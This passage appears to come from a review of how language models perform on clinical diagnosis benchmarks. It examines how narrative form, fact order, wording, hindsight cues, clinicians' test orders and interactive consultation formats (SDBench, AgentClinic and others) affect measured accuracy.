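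The qualifiers would still be useful to a model even if they hadn't helped the writer work out the case, because a model that reads the summary benefits from whatever the writer had worked out. This is the same selection signal as before, but it comes from the choice of words instead of the choice of findings.

### Seventy-five cases turned into lists

Reese and colleagues tested how much GPT-4 depended on the narrative. They used 75 NEJM cases from 2021 and 2022. An earlier team had reported that GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 64% of these cases. Reese and colleagues took only the opening section of each case, in which a doctor presents the patient.

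A text-mining program searched these sections for terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of clinical abnormalities, and recorded whether the text affirmed each one or ruled it out. A template then turned the terms into stiff sentences, taking each time period in turn. A typical sentence would say that three months before admission the patient had an enlarged spleen and gallstones, and did not have breathlessness. This process dropped any information the program failed to match to a term. Reese and colleagues therefore also made a version with past illnesses, family history, treatments and missed laboratory results added by hand.

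The researchers ran the experiment twice, in July and August 2023. OpenAI replaced the model between the two runs, and its service offered only the current version.

| GPT-4 version | What the model read | Correct diagnosis in the list | Correct diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 (July) | Original narrative | 38.7% | 17.3% |
| gpt-4-0314 (July) | Terms, periods in random order | 10.7% | 4.0% |
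| gpt-4-0613 (August) | Original narrative | 21.3% | 10.6% |
| gpt-4-0613 (August) | Terms, periods in time order | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| gpt-4-0613 (August) | Terms in time order, plus manual additions | 13.3% | 10.6% |

In July, the narratives yielded far more correct diagnoses than the terms, 29 against 8. The gap was much smaller in August, when the narratives yielded 16 and the supplemented lists 10. That difference could easily be chance in 75 cases, and each format put the correct diagnosis first 8 times. The paper also gives 19 correct diagnoses (25.3%) for the narratives in August, and does not explain why this differs from the 16.

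On either figure, accuracy on identical text fell 13 to 17 points when the version of GPT-4 changed. The August model's accuracy fell about as much when it read terms instead of the narrative. Reese and colleagues didn't measure how much the answers varied when the same version read the same case twice, so some of both differences may be noise. The randomly ordered and time-ordered lists each yielded 8 correct diagnoses, but from different versions of the model, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of chronology.

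A larger problem is that reducing a case to a list of terms changes its style and also drops facts. Reese and colleagues say they couldn't tell which change had lowered the scores. The manual additions recovered only two cases, which might suggest that style mattered more, but nobody checked that the supplemented lists were complete.

Later work shows that lost facts are part of the problem. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) tested RaDaR, a rare-disease model, on records from three hospitals. When the model was given only phenotype terms instead of the full text, its score fell from 66.9% to 35.1% at one hospital, from 72.6% to 28.6% at another, and from 84.1% to 55.6% at the third. A review of individual cases attributed part of RaDaR's lead over a system built around such terms to inaccurate extraction and missing information.

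Language models may also make poor use of the facts that remain in a feature list. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Exomiser, an older program designed for such lists, ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, about 12 percentage points more than the best language model, o1-preview. The lists therefore contained more diagnostic information than o1-preview used. The cause may have been the list format or o1-preview's more limited knowledge of rare diseases.

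Reese and colleagues regard the scores from lists as the better estimate of how GPT-4 would do in practice. They argued that privacy rules kept hospital notes away from outside models and that no doctor has time to write up an ordinary patient in the style of the NEJM. The point about time still holds, but the privacy argument is weaker now that researchers can run capable models on hospital records without sending the records elsewhere.

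### The same facts in a different order

In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) changed only the order of the facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first collected facts about a patient by requesting them step by step. It then saw the whole case except the diagnosis and ranked the facts by usefulness. Ling revealed the facts cumulatively to a fresh copy of the model, asked for a diagnosis at each step, and averaged the accuracy over the steps.

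Putting the facts that GPT-5.5 had gathered into the more useful order raised this average from 34.3% to 43.7% across 100 cases, a gain of 9.3 points (95% interval 5.5 to 13.2). When Ling reversed the order of the most useful facts from the whole case, the average fell by 26.0 points.

Averaging scores across steps produces part of these large effects. An order that puts the best clue first scores better at the early steps, even if the model reaches the same diagnosis once it has the full history. Moving the mention of Mrs Doyle's jaw to the opening paragraph would help a reader who has to guess after one paragraph. With a static vignette, the model receives the whole case at once, and Ling's figures don't show how much the opening paragraph matters in that case.

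Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to an answer in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* They split 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and revealed them to a model one at a time. After each observation, the model could wait or make a final choice from ten diagnoses. Three other language models marked the point at which the evidence first singled out the correct diagnosis. The researchers shuffled only the observations before that point, so a model that waited until then would have the same facts in either order.

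In tests of nine open-weight models, shuffling the history changed the final outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. These percentages include cases where the model answered under one order but never answered under the other. They measure disagreement, not accuracy, so they don't establish that the original order was better than a random one.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from models that answer too soon. Qwen3-8B chose a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 99.1% of cases, and a diagnosis made after three observations depends on which three came first. When both runs in a pair lasted until the evidence was sufficient, the models gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities under both orders, though some of these pairs still ended in different outcomes. On this evidence, order greatly affects a model that can stop reading early, but may have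 only a modest effect on one that has to read to the end.

### The same facts in different words

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) is the most direct test of wording. A Google model retold 1,000 MedQA questions in three voices: a clinician, a patient preoccupied with money and work, and a patient who spoke of family and tradition and described symptoms in metaphors. An automatic check confirmed that each retelling still contained every original fact.

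Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinician's voice, 54.6% in the voice of a patient worried about money, and 53.1% in the voice of a patient who used more metaphors. Pooled accuracy was 9.6 points lower in the patients' voices (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0), and every model did worse on them. In one case of frontotemporal dementia, the clinical version stated that there were no hallucinations, while the patient denied seeing "phantoms or spirits". Eight of 11 models got the clinical version right, but on the patient's version eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations.

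The voices differed in more than vocabulary, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The patients' versions were more than twice as long, about half only implied the age, and most added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The Google model also wrote them at a setting that makes its output more random. In the 106 questions where both patients' versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail, the penalty was 6.5 points (2.6 to 10.5). Wording therefore probably accounts for a good part of the 9.6-point effect, but likely not all of it. The voices were also invented, and real patients might be harder or easier for a model to follow.

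Singh and colleagues then had each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical vignette before answering. This halved the penalty and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. The models did not have access to the answer when rewriting, so hindsight does not explain the gain, but they sometimes invented plausible details. When the models filled in a fixed form instead, they were 7.1 points less accurate than with the rewritten vignette. Reese and colleagues found something similar with their lists. In both cases, the format or missing information could explain the result, since the form had no field for home remedies or exposures.

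*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) found almost no benefit from narrative form alone. The study covered 1,053 patients admitted as emergencies to an American hospital. Each patient's record listed what staff knew on arrival: the complaint, vital signs, past illnesses, allergies and family history. Language models had to pick the right diagnosis from 50 disease groups. When a model rewrote the record as a narrative, accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points (0.5 to 2.5).

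The same writing model, with the same instructions, also summarized the hospital's discharge notes, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Accuracy on these summaries was another 13.2 points higher. Since the model and style were the same, the gain must come from the content and wording of the discharge notes. Part of it comes from hindsight, and part from ordinary history that a doctor could have taken at the bedside but that the arrival record lacks.

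The 1.5 points may underestimate the effect of good storytelling, because a complaint and a set of vital signs contain little to narrate. The models were also small or medium-sized open ones, as in Singh and colleagues' tests. Still, the result makes it unlikely that prose style alone explains the 28 points that GPT-4 lost in July 2023.

#### How much any rewording changes

Language models sometimes change their answers after edits that should make no difference. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA vignettes, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. The model also changed 14.1% of its answers when the researchers only paraphrased one sentence, so the gender-swap result alone does not establish bias.

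They applied the same check to *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a set of 800 clinical texts that includes versions rewritten in different styles. The original analysis had found that changes in gender and style affected models more than they affected clinicians. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on one triage decision fell from 95.3% to 73.6% when the text used colourful language. However, the colourful texts came from only some of the sources used for the 95.3% figure, so differences between the cases may explain part of the fall.

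Random variation from rewording is a less likely explanation for the accuracy loss in Singh and colleagues' study than for most such findings. Random changes should turn some wrong answers into right ones as well as some right answers into wrong ones, but all 12 models lost accuracy. The study also compared one rewording with another, because the clinician's version was itself a paraphrase of the original question. The changed outcomes that Feng and colleagues report are harder to interpret without knowing how many outcomes a harmless paraphrase would have changed.

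Rewording a case hardly affects some models. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) found ChatGPT and Gemini fully consistent across 52 scenarios and their clinically equivalent variants, though irrelevant details changed some of their diagnoses in a separate test of ten cases. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) compared English with French, which changes the wording but keeps the facts. OpenAI's o3 showed no significant difference between the two languages. On the 226 cases that asked for the cause of an illness, which were marked out of 18, GPT-4-Turbo scored about half a point lower in French and Llama-405B nearly a point lower.

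The results for o3 fit the idea that stronger models are less sensitive to wording, but Singh and colleagues found no relation between a model's size and its loss of accuracy in models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. This evidence doesn't establish that the leading models of 2026 are immune, or that they share the weaknesses of small ones.

### Words that foreshadow the diagnosis

Researchers who use published case reports usually cut out the parts that state the answer. Hirosawa, Kawamura and colleagues (2023) did this with 52 reports in *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes*, removing the title, abstract, discussion of possible diagnoses and final diagnosis. They kept the description of each patient as published, and GPT-4, given that description, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases. The people who wrote the descriptions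 knew the diagnosis, which may have affected their wording, and removing other sections doesn't change that wording.

Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, raise this worry about their own material, 392 reports from 2022. They gave each report, without its diagnosis, to a small language model called Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured how predictable various diagnoses were as the next words. Their measure is *conditional perplexity*. If a diagnosis consists of N tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁ to x_N, then

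perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | case, earlier tokens)].

A perplexity of 40 means that the model gave each token, on average, a probability of 1 in 40. Lower values mean the diagnosis was more predictable.

The reports' final diagnoses had a median perplexity of 39.9, compared with 133.3 for wrong diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had proposed for the same patients. The two groups overlapped considerably, and a randomly chosen correct proposal had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67% of the time. On a list of ten candidates, the correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than every wrong one in only about a quarter of cases.

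A diagnosis might be predictable simply because the report uses the same words. Hirosawa and colleagues therefore adjusted for word overlap between the diagnosis and the text, exact matches, the length of both, how common the diagnosis's words were among all the candidates, and which model had proposed the diagnosis. Perplexity still helped distinguish correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Word overlap on its own separated them only weakly, at 57%, where 50% is chance.

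But word overlap captures only the most obvious hints. "Jaw claudication" suggests "giant-cell arteritis", for example, though the terms share no words. The adjustment also used a rough estimate of how often each word appeared in the scoring model's training data, which may have included some of the reports. Hirosawa and colleagues also didn't score each diagnosis against a different patient's report, which would have shown how predictable the name was regardless of the case.

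Even with these measures, perplexity couldn't show whether a diagnosis was predictable because of the history's wording or because of the medical facts. In one report, a patient had a soft-tissue lump two years after surgeons had removed a pancreatic cancer. "Metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" had a perplexity of 9.0, compared with 148.5 for the most predictable wrong diagnosis. Any honest history would mention the earlier cancer, so this diagnosis was predictable for a good medical reason.

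Zhu and colleagues have stronger evidence that individual words can reveal a diagnosis. They trained a simple classifier that weighs the words in a text and does no clinical reasoning. It identified the right disease group for 48.1% of patients from the summaries based on discharge notes, and for 33.1% from the arrival records. Deleting the names of diagnoses made almost no difference. The classifier relied instead on words such as "melena" (black stools caused by digested blood), which pointed to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus", which pointed to a blocked bowel.

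A patient with a bleeding gut may well have reported black stools on arrival, in which case "melena" is just the medical term for an ordinary finding. Or a doctor who knew about the bleeding may have gone back to make sure the word was included. Zhu and colleagues couldn't tell which, because the hospital's data contained no history written at the bedside. Either way, removing the name of the disease from a benchmark case leaves most of the lexical cues in place.

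### Separating form from content

To test form alone, researchers would have to start from notes that doctors wrote before anyone knew the diagnosis. They would list every fact in these notes, including the dates and the normal findings. Two writers who didn't know the diagnosis and one who did would each turn the list into a narrative. A checker would then confirm that all three narratives contained every fact on the list and nothing else. Singh and colleagues' retellings would not pass this check because they added information.

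One fixed version of a model would read the list and each narrative several times and answer in free text, and a marker who didn't know which text each answer came from would grade them all. The difference in accuracy between the list and the uninformed writers' narratives would measure the effect of narrative form. The difference between the two uninformed writers' narratives would show how much any rewording changes the score. If the model scored higher on the informed writer's narrative than on both of those, the extra accuracy would have to come from hindsight in the order and wording, since the facts would be the same. To isolate the effect of order, researchers could shuffle the sentences of one narrative and attach a date to each.

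Such a study needs more patients than most of the studies described here. If rewording changes whether the model is right in 15% of cases, detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy with 80% power takes about 470 cases. With 75 cases, as in Reese and colleagues' experiment, the margin of error would be nearly 9 points either way.

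## What the choice of tests reveals

Doctors rarely biopsy the artery at the temple unless they suspect giant-cell arteritis, so anyone who reads that the biopsy was ordered can guess the diagnosis before seeing the result.

Like a mentioned finding, an ordered test is evidence because it shows that somebody had a suspicion and acted on it. But the suspicion behind an order may rest on things that the note doesn't contain. The doctor may have seen the patient wince as she took off her hat, remembered a similar patient from last winter, or telephoned a rheumatologist.

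Some test orders reveal very little. Many hospitals do a full blood count on nearly everyone they admit, so finding one in a chart hardly narrows down the diagnosis. By contrast, a doctor who requests a test for antibodies to *Bartonella henselae*, the bacterium that causes cat-scratch disease, has one disease in mind. Most tests lie in between. The blood test for inflammation in Mrs Doyle's chart could mean that her doctor suspected arteritis, infection or cancer.

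Charts and published cases often print a test order and its result as a single item, such as "Bartonella antibodies negative". The order suggests that a clinician considered Bartonella infection, but the result makes that diagnosis less likely. "No loss of vision" in Mrs Doyle's note combines two conflicting clues in the same way.

### The arithmetic of an order

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of patients have a disease, and that doctors order a specific test for 60% of patients who have it and 2% of those who don't. The order alone has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 2 = 30. By Bayes' rule, it raises the odds of disease from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of about 23%, before anyone has read the result.

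Suppose also that the test is positive in 90% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it:

| 100,000 invented patients | With the disease | Without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0% |
| Doctor orders the test | 600 | 1,980 | 23.3% |
| Ordered, positive result | 540 | 99 | 84.5% |
| Ordered, negative result | 60 | 1,881 | 3.1% |
| Doctor doesn't order the test | 400 | 97,020 | 0.4% |

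A negative result lowers the probability from 23% to 3%, which is still three times the original 1%, because the order multiplied the odds by 30 and the negative result divided them by only 9.5. A patient with a negative test in the chart is therefore more likely to have the disease than a patient whose chart doesn't mention the test. The test would have to detect about 97% of cases for a negative result to bring the probability back to 1%.

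A reader who used the result but ignored the decision to order the test would put the probability at 0.1%. That would be correct if the hospital had picked patients for testing at random, but here it is about 30 times too low.

The calculation assumes the test is equally accurate in everyone who has the disease. But doctors may mostly test patients whose disease is already obvious, and the test may detect those cases more easily.

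The likelihood ratio of 30 is for a reader who knows nothing else about the patient. Let D be the disease, as before, and X everything the doctor considered when deciding whether to order the test. Among patients with the same X, the doctor has no further way to tell who has the disease, so

P(order | D, X) = P(order | not D, X).

The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a perfect reader who knew all of X would learn nothing from the order. A language model doesn't know all of X, so the order can give it information that the text lacks. Even when the text is complete, a model that reasons less well than the doctor can benefit from seeing what the doctor concluded.

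The ratio also depends on each hospital's ordering habits. If another hospital includes the same test in a standard panel, its doctors might order it for 60% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without. The ratio is then 3, and the order raises the probability of disease to only about 3%. A model trained on the first hospital's records could overestimate the risk there.

### What orders predict in hospital records

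The tests doctors order for real patients carry information about those patients. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. They first looked only at whether a patient's record contained each laboratory test, ignoring the result. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that the presence of a test was associated with survival three years later for 233 of 272 tests (86%).

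For 211 of those tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. The two hospitals typically ordered these tests at routine check-ups, and people who come in for a check-up are presumably in fairly good health.

An order for a common test can be a weak signal. About a third of the patients had a white blood cell count, and 92.9% of them survived, compared with 95.0% of all patients. These figures imply that about 48% of the patients who died had the test, compared with 33% of those who survived. The order therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 for death within the study period.

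Patients with a *normal* count at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm (91.4%). Agniel and colleagues also compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival, where timing included the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. Either the result or the timing helped to predict survival for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%).

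But timing doesn't always reflect a doctor's suspicion. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out that hospitals routinely take blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A sample taken at 4 am may therefore show only that the patient was staying in hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival.

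Predicting survival is also a different task from making a diagnosis. Doctors order more tests for sicker patients, whatever is wrong with them. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest. Knowing that Mrs Doyle is seriously ill wouldn't help a reader decide between arteritis and a brain tumour.

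Agniel and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models predicted diagnoses better when they accounted for whether doctors had ordered certain tests. They also cite Hripcsak and Albers, who found that patients with kidney failure were more likely than healthier patients to have a kidney test between 10 pm and 6 am.

#### Models that learn from clinicians' actions

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict patients' outcomes from administrative data on 42.9 million hospital admissions. Apart from demographic details, the data recorded only what clinicians had initiated. Some models received only the demographic details, others also received information available at admission, and a third group received all of this plus the first day's charges, which showed what tests clinicians had ordered but not the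 results.

The health news site Salud Digital quotes their conclusion that models trained only on such data can perform nearly as well as models trained on fuller electronic records. Access to the test results may therefore improve a model's performance surprisingly little.

This doesn't prove that the models with fuller records also relied on clinicians' actions, because two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. Hospitals also charge for treatments, and a day on a ventilator is a strong sign that a patient may die. Tests alone could therefore contribute much less.

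Still, the result is a useful benchmark for any model that works from charts. If the model does barely better than one given only a record of what clinicians did, its predictions may mostly reflect the clinicians' own judgement. That could be good enough for predicting how many beds a ward will need, but it would be little use to a doctor looking for a disease that nobody has considered, because nobody will have ordered the specific test for it.

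### When the model asks for a test that the case lacks

If the patient comes from a published case, the original doctors' choices determine which test results exist, even when a researcher tries to remove this signal by making the model choose its own tests.

Microsoft's researchers ran into this problem when they built SDBench, the set of interactive cases described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The model under test starts with a short summary and requests further information. A second model, called the Gatekeeper, answers from the published case. In early pilot studies, many requests concerned details or test results that the case didn't include, and the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available". The researchers realised that this reply revealed which lines of investigation the original doctors hadn't pursued. It also discouraged valid alternative approaches to the diagnosis.

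An invented example shows how strong the hint could be. Suppose ten diseases are equally likely and each has its own specific test. The original doctors ran each test in 60% of patients with the matching disease and 2% of the others, deciding on each test separately. The model requests all ten tests, and nine are "Not Available". Before the model reads the one available result, the probability of the matching disease has already risen from 10% to about 89%. SDBench also measures the cost of tests, which discourages ordering this many, but even one "Not Available" is a clue.

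The researchers therefore changed the Gatekeeper so that it invents a result whenever the case doesn't contain one. The result must be realistic and consistent with the rest of the case, and the Gatekeeper doesn't reveal that it is invented.

This change creates a new risk. The Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) has the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, so it may invent results that fit the diagnosis too neatly. The diagnosis should have some influence on the results, since a real scan of a patient with lymphoma would often show enlarged lymph nodes. But real tests also miss diseases, give false positives and turn up harmless abnormalities.

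The Gatekeeper could also return normal results for nearly every missing test. A run of normal results would then give the same hint as "Not Available", only less obviously.

Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies for leaks, including both replies based on the published cases and invented ones. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations of results, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight replies (1.6%), but after discussing them as a group, they judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

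This check suggests that blatant leaks are unlikely. If the 508 replies were a random sample, the true leak rate is probably below 0.6% per reply. But at 0.6%, a case with 20 replies would have an 11% chance of containing at least one leak, so some cases may still contain leaks.

Reviewing replies one at a time is also a poor way to find a slight bias, because each invented result might look plausible even if, over hundreds of cases, the results favoured the true diagnosis more often than real tests would. Researchers could look for this bias by comparing the invented results with real ones from patients who had the same disease. They could also use a model that hasn't been given the diagnosis to invent the results, and see whether the tested models' accuracy falls. Some of that fall might not be due to bias, though, because a model that hasn't been given the lymphoma diagnosis can't invent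 a realistic scan.

#### Environments that report missing tests

Some newer environments still report when a test is missing. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) turned published reports of rare diseases into interactive cases in which a model can choose from 21 physical examinations and 42 diagnostic tests. The environment explicitly reports when an examination is unavailable.

This approach avoids the risk that invented results will be biased, but it brings back the hint that SDBench's designers removed. The hint is probably weaker than in the ten-disease example, because Zhan and colleagues drew their cases from a collection covering more than 4,000 rare diseases, so few of the 42 tests can be specific to a single disease.

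However, Zhan and colleagues also used the environment to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Over nearly 37,000 practice consultations, the model had plenty of opportunity to learn what a missing test implies, and the reward may have encouraged it to do so. In cases with images, a correct diagnosis earned full credit only if the model had obtained the specialist report on every image, and it earned a tenth of the credit if the model had obtained none.

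The reward was meant to make the model gather evidence before answering. But a case contains only the images that the original doctors ordered and the authors published, so the model was also rewarded for repeating those choices.

This training raised the model's accuracy from 24.7% to 37.1% on 2,500 test cases. The model also obtained more of the available test findings, up from 57.1% to 73.2%. Part of the improvement may come from better medical reasoning, and part from learning which tests published cases usually contain. The trained model also beat other models of similar size on three other interactive benchmarks, so it probably learned more than the patterns of one environment. But two of those benchmarks also use exam questions or journal cases, which may share some of those patterns.

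Telling a model that a test is missing is appropriate when a study measures how well it reads existing charts, because charts in a hospital have the same gaps. It is artificial when the study measures how well the model investigates a new patient, since a doctor at the bedside can order a test that nobody has done.

#### Results that arrive in stages

Other researchers give the model examination results in a fixed order. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) used 188 real respiratory cases, each divided into three stages. At the first stage, a model reads how the patient presented, lists possible diagnoses and recommends examinations. At the second, it receives new results and revises its list.

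These results come from the tests the patient actually had, so a model that recommended the wrong tests may still receive results from the right ones. Its revised diagnosis then depends partly on which tests the doctors chose. Cao and Chen score the model's test recommendations separately from its final diagnosis, so poor recommendations can lower its score even if the diagnosis is right.

### When an order counts as a suspicion

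Some test orders are so specific that researchers can treat them as equivalent to a written suspicion. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* did this in a review of 113 patients' records from two Chinese hospitals. The review tested whether RaDaR, the study's rare-disease model, could identify a disease before the patient's doctors suspected it, so the reviewers had to establish when the doctors first suspected it.

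They dated the suspicion to the first visit at which the notes named the disease or a doctor ordered a highly specific test for it, such as the test for *Bartonella* antibodies. Whole-genome sequencing and general pathology on an unidentified tumour didn't count because they aren't aimed at any particular disease. Two reviewers did the dating independently, and a senior specialist settled their disagreements.

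RaDaR then read each patient's records visit by visit and listed up to ten possible diseases each time. The researchers cut off the last set of notes just before the doctors first mentioned their suspicion. RaDaR listed the correct disease at an earlier visit than the doctors did for 61% of patients and at the same visit for 26%. It missed the disease in the remaining 13%.

Cutting the notes this way removes more of the selection signal than deleting the name of the disease would, because it also removes test orders that point to that disease. Less specific orders remain, however. An order for whole-genome sequencing suggests that the doctor suspects a genetic disease, even if it doesn't show which one. Other orders may also reflect suspicions the doctor hadn't yet written down.

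Each new imaging or procedural item at a visit was associated with 15% higher odds that a wrong answer from RaDaR would become right (P = 0.030). New laboratory findings and new symptoms showed no significant association. An imaging item includes both the decision to do a scan and what the scan showed, so either could explain the link.

One patient had a 16-year history of fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body. Earlier genetic tests, including gene sequencing of a blood sample, had been negative. At the first visit, RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum, a disease caused by a mutation that arises after conception. Only some of the body's cells carry the mutation, so blood tests often miss it. The doctors considered the disease at the fourth visit, and genetic testing of the affected tissue later supported the diagnosis.

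The negative tests could have helped RaDaR, because they showed that earlier doctors had suspected a genetic cause and because a negative blood test is what one might expect from this disease. But one-sided overgrowth is a strong clue, so RaDaR might have given the same answer without the tests. Researchers could find out by deleting the tests from the record and rerunning RaDaR several times.

### Separating the order from the result

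The same study gives a rough idea of how much tests can add. It ran RaDaR on two versions of RareArena, a large set of published rare-disease cases. When the cases ended before diagnostic tests such as genome sequencing, RaDaR listed the correct disease among its first five choices 42.5% of the time. When they ended just before the final diagnosis, that figure rose to 70.3%. The two versions don't contain exactly the same patients, so differences between the cases may explain some of the 28-point gap. The gap also combines the effect of knowing which tests were ordered with the effect of knowing their results.

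The most direct way to separate these effects would be to give a language model the names of the tests without their results. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues came close to this by using charges, but their models predicted outcomes and also had information about treatments.

Researchers could start with charts of patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. They would cut each chart at a fixed point before the diagnosis and prepare four versions:

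| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complaint, history and physical examination |
| 2 | The same, plus the names of the tests ordered |
| 3 | The same as version 2, plus the results |
| 4 | Version 1, plus the list of tests from another patient with the same complaint |

Suppose the model diagnosed 40% of patients correctly from version 1, 52% from version 2 and 60% from version 3. The test orders would then account for 12 of the 20 percentage points gained between versions 1 and 3. The fourth version, with another patient's list, is needed because any list of tests might improve accuracy by prompting the model to consider more diseases. If that list helped as much as the patient's own, the gain wouldn't come from the doctor's suspicion about this patient.

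The researchers should then repeat the comparison without the disease-specific tests, using a rule like the one in the RaDaR study. If the 12-point gain disappeared, it would have come from a few test orders that point to the diagnosis. If most of the gain remained, the general pattern of testing would also be informative.

The lists should come from the hospital's ordering system, because a published case contains only the tests its authors chose to include. For patients who also appear in a published case, researchers could run version 2 once with the hospital's list and once with the published one. If the model did better with the published list, the difference would measure how much the authors' choice of tests had helped it.

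## Making the model gather the findings itself

In an *interactive case*, a model starts with a few facts about the patient and learns the rest only by asking questions or ordering tests. No one has picked out the relevant findings for it. If a model scores lower on interactive cases than on the same cases in written form, its written score probably depended partly on clinicians having already gathered and selected the findings. But a conversation also creates difficulties that have little to do with curation, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of curation alone.

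### From a written case to a consultation

To convert Mrs Doyle's finished case, a researcher would first cut it down to an opening summary, such as "A 72-year-old woman has had headaches for five weeks." A second language model would receive the full case and play the patient, told to reveal only what the tested model asks about. It would mention her aching jaw only if the tested model asked about chewing. Once the tested model named a disease or ran out of turns, a judge, usually another language model, would compare its answer with the published diagnosis.

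SDBench, the set of interactive cases from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, makes the model request findings in 304 consecutive NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025. Each case opens with a two- or three-sentence summary. The Gatekeeper, which holds the case file, rejects vague requests, so the model has to order a specific test, such as a full blood count, rather than "blood work". The Gatekeeper reveals scans only when the model orders them and does not interpret results. SDBench also prices every test and adds $300 for each visit.

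The Judge in SDBench is OpenAI's o3, which marks each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct. A diagnosis earns a 4 if it names the right disease but misses a secondary detail that would hardly change the treatment. Physicians marked 112 of the same diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) divides the roles differently, using one model as the patient and another to report test results. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes AgentClinic and by default allows up to 20 turns before the model must give its diagnosis.

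Interactive cases also differ in how much they reveal at the start. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), the opening text contains the main complaint, the current and past medical history and "other relevant information". A model that starts from there mostly has to choose tests, because someone else has already decided what to ask the patient and recorded the answers.

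### How far scores fall

*Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* compared how four models performed on original vignettes and on the same cases turned into conversations. It used 815 diagnostic cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a series of teaching cases in a medical journal. In the conversations, one language model played the patient, and another supplied examination findings, laboratory results and imaging on request.

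| Model | Vignette, multiple choice | Conversation, multiple choice | Conversation, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.8% | 69.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 51.3% | 20.7% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 70.9% | 49.7% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.0% | 34.0% | 9.3% |

Switching from vignette to conversation while keeping the answer options lowered accuracy by about 11 points for o1, 23 for GPT-4o, 21 for LLaMA-3-70B and 35 for the DeepSeek model. Removing the options then lowered it by another 25 to 37 points. For every model except DeepSeek's, removing the options lowered accuracy more than the switch to conversation did.

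The models in the last two rows are closely related. The DeepSeek model is a LLaMA-3-70B that its makers retrained on the output of R1, their larger reasoning model. The two scored within two points of each other on the vignettes, but the retrained one scored almost 16 points lower in conversation. Since both had the same cases and simulated patient, the retrained model's larger drop must come from how it conducted or used the conversation. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

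Johri, Jeong and colleagues, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (2025), found a similar drop with a method they call CRAFT-MD. They used 2,000 vignettes: 1,800 from MedQA and 200 on skin diseases, 100 of which they wrote themselves so that no model could have seen them. With four options to choose from, GPT-4 fell from 82.0% on vignettes to 62.7% in conversation. GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model fell by about as much. LLaMA-2-7b fell by less than eight points, but it had less room to fall because it scored only 39.5% on the vignettes and random guessing gives 25%.

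AgentClinic also uses cases based on MedQA, but without answer options. Schmidgall and colleagues reported that accuracy could fall below a tenth of a model's score on the original questions. In the version of *AgentClinic* published in 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of the cases, GPT-4 51.6%, GPT-4o 34.2% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. Three physicians working under the same limits averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. Interviewing a simulated patient in at most 20 turns is evidently hard for some doctors too, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model depends on curated text.

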